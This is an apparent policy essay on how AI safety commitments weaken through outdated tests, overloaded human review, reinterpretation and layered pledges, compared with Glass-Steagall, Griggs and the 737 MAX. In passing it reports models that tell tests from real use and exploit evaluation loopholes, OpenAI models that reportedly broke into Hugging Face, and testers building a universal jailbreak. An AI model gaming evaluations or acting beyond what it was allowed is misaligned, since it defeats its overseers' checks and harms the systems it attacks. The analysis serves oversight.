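Replacing computing power with another single measure would probably create a similar problem. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had suggested that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same loss, according to Radar Digital, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A limit based on loss alone would have applied equally to all three. Evaluation conditions varied, so small differences in score may mean little, but the pattern fits what is known about reinforcement learning. Kaplan also warns that such a limit could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which might create new safety problems.

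Anthropic proposes instead to combine evidence of what finished models can do, how well they can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models AI already does. This combination should go out of date more slowly than a single number, but it would also give the people who apply it more room for interpretation, the same trade-off that divided Hacker from Mahoney and Thelen.

### Tests that no longer tell models apart

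Tests also become less useful as models improve. Once nearly all models get high marks, the results no longer distinguish one from another. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent when the test came out in 2020, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023, GPT-4o scored 88.7 per cent in 2024, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. No model can get much above 93 per cent without cheating, because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

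A rule written in 2020 might have required an extra safety review for any model scoring at least five points above the previous record. GPT-4 would have triggered it easily. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would not have, because they raised the score by only 2.3 and 1.5 points. After that, no model could have triggered it legitimately, since five points above GPT-4.1's 90.2 is more than the highest score a model could legitimately reach. Companies could have kept running the test and filing the results for years, in full compliance, while their models became far more capable without triggering the review.

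No law required companies to use MMLU, and they dropped it when it stopped being informative, so it did not drift in this sense. The risk of drift is greater when a rule names a particular test or sets a particular score. One popular reform is to make the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks measurable, which makes them easier for outsiders to check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates AI companies on their safety practices, urges several of them to do this. But if the thresholds are scores on today's tests, someone has to replace the tests when they become too easy for new models.

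The effect of an outdated test also depends on what a company must do when the result is unclear. A model that gets full marks on an easy biology exam may or may not be able to help someone make a weapon. Safeguards apply if the rule requires them unless tests show that the model is safe, but if it requires them only once tests show that the model is dangerous, the company can say that the exam was too easy to prove anything. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

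The same report warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a required test can miss a dangerous capability even when its questions are still hard enough.

### Human review and the number of decisions

Many oversight commitments promise that a person will check an AI system's decisions. Such a promise can drift even if the system stays the same, because the number of decisions grows.

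Ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day checking an AI system's decisions have 3,600 minutes between them. If the system makes 200 decisions a day, they can spend 18 minutes on each, enough time to open the file and look for something the system missed. At 10,000 decisions a day, they have about 22 seconds for each. A person still approves every decision, as the rule requires, but the organisation would need 500 reviewers to get back to 18 minutes.

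The organisation could check a sample instead. With 18 minutes for each case, ten reviewers can examine 200 of the day's 10,000 decisions, or 2 per cent. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 are badly wrong and that the reviewers recognise every mistake they see. On average they will find two, and they have about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one. Sampling is a fairly good way to learn that a system has a problem, but it lets about 98 of the 100 bad decisions through. It also breaks a promise to review everything, so an organisation that preferred it would have to change the rule openly, which attracts more attention than keeping the rule and letting the time for each case shrink.

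Oversight policies can also fail for reasons other than the passage of time. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are unable to perform the oversight the policies require. Green adds that the policies do harm, because having a human overseer lends legitimacy to faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing their problems.

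A later experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), supports the first of these conclusions. In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending choices with advice from an AI system. Some got advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one that the researchers had designed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The study dealt with bias rather than workload, so it doesn't show how fast review deteriorates as decisions multiply. But it suggests that a reviewer with plenty of time may still miss the errors that the review is meant to catch.

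These findings make it harder to diagnose drift. If reviewers with 18 minutes would have approved nearly everything anyway, the safeguard was weak from the beginning and the growing caseload made little difference. To show drift, an organisation would need records from before the caseload grew, such as how often reviewers overruled the system and how often they were right to. An overrule rate that fell from 5 per cent to almost nothing as the caseload grew would be good evidence, unless the system had also become more accurate.

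AI companies face the volume problem in their own research, where agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) now do part of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish figures on how well people can oversee these agents and intervene in what they do. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators check its figures. Regular publication would let outsiders see whether oversight was weakening while the wording of the rule stayed the same.

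A company can rely heavily on a human's final decision when it defends military use of its AI. Anthropic limits the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use. Interviewers later asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children during the campaign against Iran. According to the Future of Life Institute, which cites press reports, Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision.

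Amodei may well be right about the wording. If the red line forbids only weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, a human decision is enough to comply. But his answer doesn't distinguish between someone who approves a target after an hour with the evidence and someone who approves one every few seconds, since both make the final decision. Whether the limit restrained anything in this case depends on how many targets each officer approved, how long they had, what they could see besides the system's recommendation, and how often they rejected a target.

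## Conversion: the same words are read to permit more

Amodei's answer about the strike depended on what counts as a human's final decision. If people came to understand that phrase differently, Anthropic's red line could permit more or less with the same wording, which would be conversion.

Conversion tends to happen in small steps, starting with a term that has several reasonable meanings. Mahoney and Thelen mention unemployment benefits for people who are "actively seeking work", a phrase that officials have to turn into a practical test. Suppose an office has always required five job applications a week. In a bad year it accepts four, which few people would call unreasonable. Four becomes normal practice, so an official who later proposes three only has to justify a drop of one. After a few more rounds, a single application might be enough, although nobody proposed going from five to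 one and the law's wording has not changed.

The political scientist Jack Knight assumed that such ambiguity would decline over time, or that people would resolve it by making rules more formal. Mahoney and Thelen think it is permanent, because no rule can cover every situation and people who stand to gain from the gaps will keep trying to exploit them. American bank regulators defined a vague word with an exact number in 1987, then raised the number twice in the next ten years.

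### Section 20 of the Glass-Steagall Act

In 1933, after thousands of bank failures, Congress separated ordinary banking from most of the securities business. The four sections of the Banking Act that did this are usually called the Glass-Steagall Act. Section 20, which dealt with companies under the same ownership as a bank, barred banks in the Federal Reserve System from affiliating with any firm "engaged principally" in issuing, underwriting or distributing securities. (An underwriter typically buys a new issue of shares or bonds and resells it, taking the loss if investors don't want it.) The Act did not define "principally".

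By the 1980s, large companies were raising short-term money by selling commercial paper, a tradable IOU, instead of borrowing from banks. The banks wanted to underwrite that paper. Congress could not agree on a reform, so the banks applied to the Federal Reserve Board, which supervises the holding companies that own banks.

On 30 April 1987 the Board voted three to two to allow Citicorp, J.P. Morgan and Bankers Trust to underwrite commercial paper, mortgage-backed securities and some municipal bonds through subsidiaries. Its chairman, Paul Volcker, was in the minority. The Board interpreted "principally" to cover any substantial activity, which is stricter than the everyday sense of "mainly". But it did not count the securities that banks could already deal in directly, chiefly US government bonds. A subsidiary that dealt only in securities could therefore comply, as long as the restricted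 kinds brought in no more than 5 per cent of its gross revenue.

The Securities Industry Association, which represented the banks' competitors, sued. In early 1988 a federal appeals court upheld the Board's reading but struck down an additional limit on market share, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Competitive Equality Banking Act of 1987 had frozen new approvals until March 1988, which gave Congress time to legislate. The freeze expired without a new law. The Senate passed a reform bill later that month, but the House never did.

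In January 1989 the Board added corporate bonds and, subject to a later review, shares. That September it raised the revenue limit to 10 per cent, the top of the range it had treated as insubstantial in 1987. In 1996 it stopped counting some interest income towards the limit, and that December it raised the limit to 25 per cent. It said that years of supervising these subsidiaries had shown the old limit to be tighter than the Act required.

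When a limit is set as a share of total revenue, the amount it allows grows faster than the percentage. If a subsidiary earns E from unrestricted business and the limit is a fraction p of its total revenue, it can earn at most pE / (1 − p) from restricted business. The table shows this maximum for a subsidiary with $950 million of unrestricted revenue.

| Year of the decision | Limit | Most it could earn from restricted securities (illustration) |
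|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 5 per cent | $50 million |
| 1989 | 10 per cent | $106 million |
| 1996 | 25 per cent | $317 million |

Between 1987 and 1996 the limit rose fivefold, and the restricted revenue permitted for a given amount of unrestricted revenue rose more than sixfold. A bank could gain more room by moving its government bond business into the subsidiary. Under the 1987 limit, the subsidiary needed $19 of government bond revenue for every $1 of revenue from restricted business. Under the 1996 limit, it needed only $3.

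With the limit at 25 per cent, banks could buy established securities firms, and several did so in 1997, among them Bankers Trust, which bought Alex. Brown. In 1998 Citicorp merged with Travelers, which owned the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney. Travelers also had large insurance businesses, which a different banking law barred the merged group from keeping, so the Board approved the merger on condition that the group comply within two years. In November 1999, before that deadline, Congress passed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which lifted the insurance restriction and repealed section 20, though the safeguard had already lost most of its effect by then.

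The Board had a good defence. Elsewhere in the same Act, Congress barred securities firms from taking deposits "to any extent whatever". For affiliates it used a weaker word, "principally", so it presumably meant to allow them some securities business. On the ordinary meaning of that word, the Board might have allowed nearly half. The Board gave its reasons publicly and imposed rules to separate the subsidiaries from the insured banks. A court had upheld its approach, and Congress could have overruled the Board at any time.

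That defence is convincing on the law, but a lawful reading can still reduce what a rule prevents. In 1986 a group like Citicorp could not underwrite company shares in the United States, but by the end of 1997 it could own a large firm that did. Many economists thought the separation was outdated and welcomed the change. Whether it did harm is a separate dispute. Each time, the Board's critics had a dated order with a number in it and a court that would hear their objection.

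### The clause behind the Codex dispute

Critics of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex release accuse the company of breaking a clause in a table in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Each row lists a capability threshold, the harm it could lead to, and the required safeguards. For High cyber capability, the last column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal use. That column contains no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" are in the middle column, where they introduce the danger that a model might get past OpenAI's own controls.

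The Midas Project interprets the table as requiring the safeguards for any model that reaches the High cyber capability threshold. OpenAI interprets the safeguards as a response to the danger in the middle column, which in its view arises only if the model can also work independently for long periods.

Other parts of the framework give each side some support. The heading of the last column calls the safeguards "risk-specific", and staff are supposed to choose safeguards by first working out how a harm could come about, which favours OpenAI. But the framework also lists a model's lack of autonomy among the arguments staff can use in a safeguards report, which explains why the protections are good enough. This suggests OpenAI should have written the report and made its argument there, for its Safety Advisory Group to assess, instead of treating the lack of autonomy as a reason not to write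 one.

The long-range autonomy row of a second table requires a misalignment safeguards report for models with High capability in any tracked category. This could cover every High model or only those that are also autonomous. If it covers every High model, it would also have applied to several earlier models that OpenAI had rated High in biology. Either the company never read the rule that way or it had been failing to meet it for months.

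In April 2025, before anyone had a stake in the answer, the review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarised the clause much as the Midas Project later did, but added "probably". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which gives the Midas Project's own account of the dispute, reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler concluded after the release that the language was not ambiguous. On balance the text favours the Midas Project's reading, though OpenAI's is not absurd.

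OpenAI's reading also made the safeguard depend on long-range autonomy, which the company had admitted it could not measure well. A spokesperson told Nolan that substitute tests had not shown such autonomy and that internal experts had confirmed the result. The evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80 per cent of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 53 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI took the model's performance to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw that it was still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage cyber operations run by the security company Irregular.

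The company rated the model High in cyber capability because tests could not rule that out, but it left the safeguards off because it had no evidence that the model was autonomous enough to require them. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, the safeguards might well have applied even on its own narrow reading.

On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have needed better protections before using the model widely inside the company. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but the system only reviewed activity afterward. The company acknowledged that this did not prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguards report would require.

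By July 2026 OpenAI had models that seemed to meet even the narrower condition. The ones that broke into Hugging Face reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project asked "where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, 2026). The break-in also started a second argument, over the wording of the Critical cyber threshold. A model can reach that threshold in two ways, one of which is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Johnston conceded that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough to count.

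OpenAI did not use that gap for long. In August it treated Astra as possibly Critical. OpenAI says the monitoring it introduced for that model also covered training and could trigger a security response to interrupt risky activity. This is much closer to the protection critics had expected in February, but it came after the break-in.

The Codex case so far involves only one contested reading, whereas a series of wider readings followed the Federal Reserve's 1987 order. OpenAI has said it will write its narrower meaning into future versions of the framework, which would make that reading the starting point for the next dispute.

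According to Gallagher, two other companies narrowed a rule by deciding which models it covered. In August 2025 xAI published a policy against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Although the limit was an exact number, xAI could still decide which models it applied to.

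Google had promised new evaluations for updates with "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026 an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first answered that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that it had run further safety tests. It may well have done so, but outsiders could not see the results when the update came out.

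### What regulators have done since

Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model is released. After a release, California Attorney General Rob Bonta can enforce SB 53, but by early December 2026, ten months after the Codex release, his office had announced no action on the Codex claim. By comparison, the securities industry had a court ruling on the Federal Reserve's 1987 order in less than ten months.

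In September the Midas Project made further accusations, alleging that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times during the year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May OpenAI had published a policy for complying with the law, in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied, and pointed out that its Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach. If the allegation is right, this looks more like a plain breach than conversion, since OpenAI has offered no reading of the policy under which the tiers were unnecessary.

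Bonta has instead taken legal action against OpenAI over Hugging Face. His office announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models without adequate safeguards when it knew they were dangerous, and of misleading the public about its precautions. It also alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

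The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, although the unfair competition law can also cover business practices that break other statutes. This route may be easier for the state, because Bonta can show that OpenAI misled people about how closely it watched its models without proving what one cell of a table meant in February. A court could also decide the whole case without settling the Codex dispute.

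OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). OpenAI does not oppose all regulation of this kind, and in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had earlier fought (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

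### Two institutes with new names

A government can also convert a whole institution by keeping its staff and structure but giving it a different purpose. In 2025, Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes, and many people suspected that safety was no longer the institutes' purpose.

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, carry out safety research and share what it learned. Its founding document listed four subjects for testing: misuse, effects on society, the security of the systems, and loss of human control. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government emphasised weapons, cyberattacks and crime in its announcement, and created a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. It also said the institute would not focus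 on bias or freedom of speech.

The institute's published work changed less than the announcement suggested. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, covered loss of control, political persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots as well as hacking and biological risks. Its 2026 record of unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models also concerns control, one of the institute's original subjects.

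The American institute changed more. The Biden administration created it in late 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a research agency that writes voluntary technical standards. The institute drafted guidance for developers on preventing misuse of their models, and in August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. His department kept voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks among the center's tasks. It also directed the center to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

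CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025, combined the old purpose with the new one. It reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were far more likely than those built on American models to obey malicious instructions, which is useful to anyone choosing a model. It also compared the two countries' models on performance and cost, and measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated the Chinese government's positions.

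Both institutes kept testing American models before release. OpenAI said they had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex. The British testers needed about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a method for getting past the model's safeguards on many requests. CAISI measured the model's hacking ability and used the model to find previously unknown bugs in other companies' software. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would also work with government agencies to test Astra.

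In Britain, the government changed the institute's name and emphasis but kept most of its function. The clearest loss is its work on bias. In the United States, the testing survived, but the same office now has to protect American companies from foreign rules while checking their models for dangers. That conflict of purposes could weaken its oversight even if no one cancels a test. The public would struggle to tell, because it learns many of the results only from the companies, in a few paragraphs of a system card.

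Ministers could redirect both institutes without asking the legislature because no statute defined what "safety" required them to do. Neither case is pure conversion, though, since ministers announced the new aims openly.

### The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission

Interpretation can also give a weak safeguard more force than its authors intended. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could investigate complaints and try to broker a settlement, but it could not sue a private employer or order one to change its practices.

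The Act did let workers sue on their own, and it contained an ambiguous term. Employers could use a "professionally developed ability test" if they did not design, intend or use it to discriminate. The commission's officials issued guidelines that accepted only tests related to the job. Civil rights lawyers then raised the question in a lawsuit against Duke Power, a North Carolina utility. The company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs, and these requirements kept out far more Black applicants than white ones.

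In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the Act could forbid such requirements even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, unless they were related to the work. The Court gave "great deference" to the commission's guidelines, so an agency that could not issue binding orders helped shape a rule that bound employers across the country.

As in the Glass-Steagall case, a term was unclear, an agency was willing to interpret it, and a court agreed. Congress again acted later, this time to strengthen the safeguard. It gave the commission the power to sue in 1972. In 1991, after the Supreme Court had narrowed the rule from *Griggs*, Congress wrote the rule into the statute.

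The partnership between officials and civil rights groups that Mahoney and Thelen describe depended on workers' right to sue. Only the Attorney General's office can sue under SB 53, so the Midas Project and other outside critics of a company's narrow reading can publish their objections but can't use that law to get a judge to rule on them.

The commission's stronger role has not proved permanent either. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional discrimination, and the commission later moved to close its pending complaints of that kind. The 1991 text remains law and workers can still sue under it, but they can no longer count on help from the commission, which first argued for the rule.

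## Layering: new pledges, exceptions and channels beside the old rule

Where a rule's wording is too clear for conversion, people who want more freedom can add something beside it, often an easier route to the same approval. If most applicants take that route, the old procedure covers few cases, even if it remains just as strict. An exception removes some cases from the rule, and a later starting date removes whatever happens before that date. A newer promise on the same subject weakens the old one less directly. Journalists and officials start checking companies against the new text and may stop asking about the earlier one.

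These changes add up. If four exceptions each remove 15 per cent of the cases that a rule still covers, the rule keeps 52 per cent of its original coverage, and its defenders may not have thought any one exception worth opposing. But additions can also make up for weaknesses in an old rule, so it matters what happens to the decisions that used to depend on it.

### Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

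The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that a new airliner's design meets federal safety standards before the plane can carry passengers in the United States. Congress has never repealed that requirement, but manufacturers' employees have come to make most of the detailed findings on the agency's behalf.

The government began relying on private inspectors in the 1920s. For decades the FAA picked individual engineers at the manufacturers, and these engineers dealt directly with FAA specialists. In 2005 the FAA adopted a rule allowing it to delegate to whole companies, and Boeing received this authority in 2009. From then on Boeing selected the employees who did this work, whom it called authorized representatives, and they reported to Boeing managers. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500.

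The FAA also delegated more as work on the 737 MAX went on. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. In early October 2018, Congress passed a law that required the FAA to delegate fully any function listed in a company's approved manual unless it found a safety reason not to.

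This is roughly what Mahoney and Thelen would expect for a clear rule with strong defenders. A proposal to let airliners fly without certificates would have failed, but more delegation sounded efficient.

Later that October a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single sensor had given it a false reading.

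The Democratic majority on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report on the Boeing 737 MAX in September 2020. The report found that at least four authorized representatives knew the result of a 2012 simulator test and that none of them told the FAA. In that test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. In 2013 Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training, and an authorized representative agreed that they could treat it as an addition to an existing system.

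The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure. It found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists on at least two safety questions, one of them about the MAX.

Boeing and the FAA both said the plane complied with the regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant plane could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system needed repair.

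Delegation has serious defenders. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Manufacturers' engineers usually know a new design better than any outsider could. American airlines went from 2009 to 2018 without a passenger dying in an accident, though most of their planes had been approved before Boeing received its new authority. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that the FAA should build on it.

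These arguments justify using the manufacturers' engineers. They are a weaker defence of the 2005 change, which affected who chose those engineers and whom they answered to. An FAA specialist who never hears about a test can't act on it, whatever legal authority the agency has kept. Still, the FAA did know something about MCAS, and it might have missed the danger even under the older arrangement.

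Congress kept delegation when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, but the FAA must now approve each person a company selects to do the delegated work and assign its own advisers to stay in touch with them. Company managers who interfere with the delegated work face penalties. The agency must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings that rely on those assumptions.

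Congress soon made an exception to the reform. The FAA had let Boeing keep an older cockpit alerting system in the MAX after the company argued that a modern one would be impractical. The 2020 law barred the agency, after 27 December 2022, from certifying airliners without modern alerting. Two more versions of the MAX were still waiting for approval as that date approached, so Congress exempted them. In return, it required Boeing to add two other safety features, which airlines would also have to fit to MAX planes already in service. Whether this was a good trade is debatable, but Congress made it in public.

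### Three sets of voluntary pledges

AI companies have made broad safety pledges at least three times in about three years. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to eight commitments at the Biden White House. Nvidia joined that September. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and a few others, including Nvidia, signed later.

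The third pledge is the September 2026 agreement that Trump called morally binding. Duball reported it as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but the text Trump posted online is titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The two are almost certainly the same agreement, since the date, the six companies and the contents match. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document with the signatures on one page. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier pledges, were not among the six.

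The table compares the promises. Red-teaming means trying to make a model do harm. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a thief would need them to copy the model. For 2026, the table uses the four "layers" of control and the other terms that Mascellino reports.

| Promise | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for dangerous capabilities | Red-teaming by staff and outsiders | The same, plus risk assessment throughout a model's life | Internal monitoring during training and deployment |
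| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | No | Yes | Not listed |
| Hold back a model if its risks stay above them | No | Yes | Not listed |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Publish models' capabilities and limits | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
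| Research harms to society | Yes, naming bias and privacy | Yes, in general terms | Not listed |
| Use AI on society's biggest problems | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Share information | With other companies and governments | Yes | Regular meetings on standards and best practice |
| Keep models from breaking into other systems | Not by name | Not by name | Yes |
| Have an outside auditor or evaluator check the controls | No | Companies explain what role outsiders have, if any | Yes |
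| Have independent directors oversee the controls | No | Companies assign responsibility internally | Yes |

The Seoul pledge left the 2023 promises largely intact and added to them. It repeated all eight, some in shorter form, and introduced risk thresholds and a duty to publish a safety framework. In its strongest sentence, companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds.

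The 2026 accord goes beyond the earlier texts on audits and boards. The 2023 red-teaming promise had outsiders attack a model, whereas an auditor under the accord would assess whether the company's own controls work. The accord also covers models that hack systems unintentionally, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents. But it omits the earlier promise to hold back a dangerous model, along with the thresholds and public reporting. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company's monitoring works even if no one has agreed what the company must do when the monitoring finds something.

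No signatory appears to have declared the older pledges over. The companies that signed in 2023 said they intended their commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". A company could argue that California's SB 53 or the EU AI Act now covers some of those issues, but neither covers all eight promises, and no signatory seems to have made that argument. In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed a list of the 2023 commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, mentions that frontier developers "have already adopted White House voluntary commitments". This suggests that OpenAI regarded the commitments as current, although the paper gives no year for them.

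Governments also built on the 2023 pledge. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) cites former White House adviser Ben Buchanan, who said that the G7's code of conduct for AI developers drew heavily on it. The same article describes a pledge with a much clearer ending, the AI Elections Accord, which companies signed at the 2024 Munich Security Conference to limit AI's risks to elections. The accord expired at the end of that year, and the 2025 conference saw no effort to replace it. People who wanted its protection knew they had lost it.

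The status of the Seoul promise to hold back dangerous models is less certain. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Anthropic had made a similar promise in Seoul and has not publicly withdrawn it. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did, so it may not have broken the pledge. Still, a reader of the Seoul list today can't tell whether the promise binds Anthropic, and the 2026 accord, which Anthropic also signed, doesn't settle the question.

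The accord is only two months old, so it is too early to say that it has weakened the older promises. Showing that would require a case in which a company declined to do something it had promised in 2023 or 2024 and cited the accord instead. The older pledges may never have constrained companies much. One warning sign, though, is that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said of the accord that "this is a start", according to Duball, although Meta had signed both of the earlier pledges.

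Government testing has had similar additions. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to let the government test their models. Officials based these agreements on renegotiated Biden-era ones, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes Trump's June order to set up a voluntary framework that might give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release.

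Testing by more companies is a gain, and these agreements probably strengthened oversight. But in August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had decided not to publish the framework for vetting models. Outsiders therefore can't compare its terms with the older ones or see whether companies dropped any earlier obligation in exchange.

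Some of these pledges may also not be entirely voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer. If that is right, a pledge with no formal penalty can still have force, but that force would depend on what officials want at the time, which may have little to do with the text the companies signed.

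### A legal document beside a voluntary one

In December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its obligations under the law. It could have used its existing Responsible Scaling Policy as the safety framework the law requires, but it kept the two separate. It described the older policy as a voluntary one that could go further than the law or differ from it.

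If Anthropic fails to follow the compliance framework, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Nobody can sue under that part of the law merely because Anthropic has departed from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The law still has some force over the voluntary policy, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If Anthropic claimed that an outsider had reviewed its compliance with the policy when no review had taken place, the Attorney General might have a case. But if the company openly announced that it was cancelling the review, there would be no false statement to prosecute.

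The effect of this layering depends largely on which promises appear only in the voluntary policy. According to Williams and Freund, the policy now commits Anthropic to a yearly outside check on its main procedures and to Risk Reports every three to six months explaining why it went ahead with its models. They note that these reports broadly cover what SB 53 and the EU's code of practice already require companies to report, so for that information the voluntary and legal requirements reinforce each other. The policy also comes with a Frontier Safety Roadmap of "ambitious but achievable" goals, which Anthropic expressly says are not hard commitments.

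Companies have a respectable reason to separate the document the state can enforce from their voluntary policy. If ambitious sentences could lead to fines, company lawyers would remove them. A modest enforceable document and a bolder policy that the public can judge could together be better than a single cautious text. Separating them also makes it easier to retreat. When Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026, it changed the voluntary policy, so the removal did not by itself raise a question about compliance with SB 53.

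When critics complained that the risk tiers promised in OpenAI's legal compliance policy were missing, the company pointed to its voluntary Preparedness Framework. With two documents in force, a company can answer a complaint about one by citing the other. A regulator could prevent much of this confusion by requiring a short table that lists each safety promise and the document, if any, that makes it legally binding.

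### Later dates in Europe

The EU AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. Providers must manage risks, keep records and design their systems so people can oversee them. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for most such uses, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

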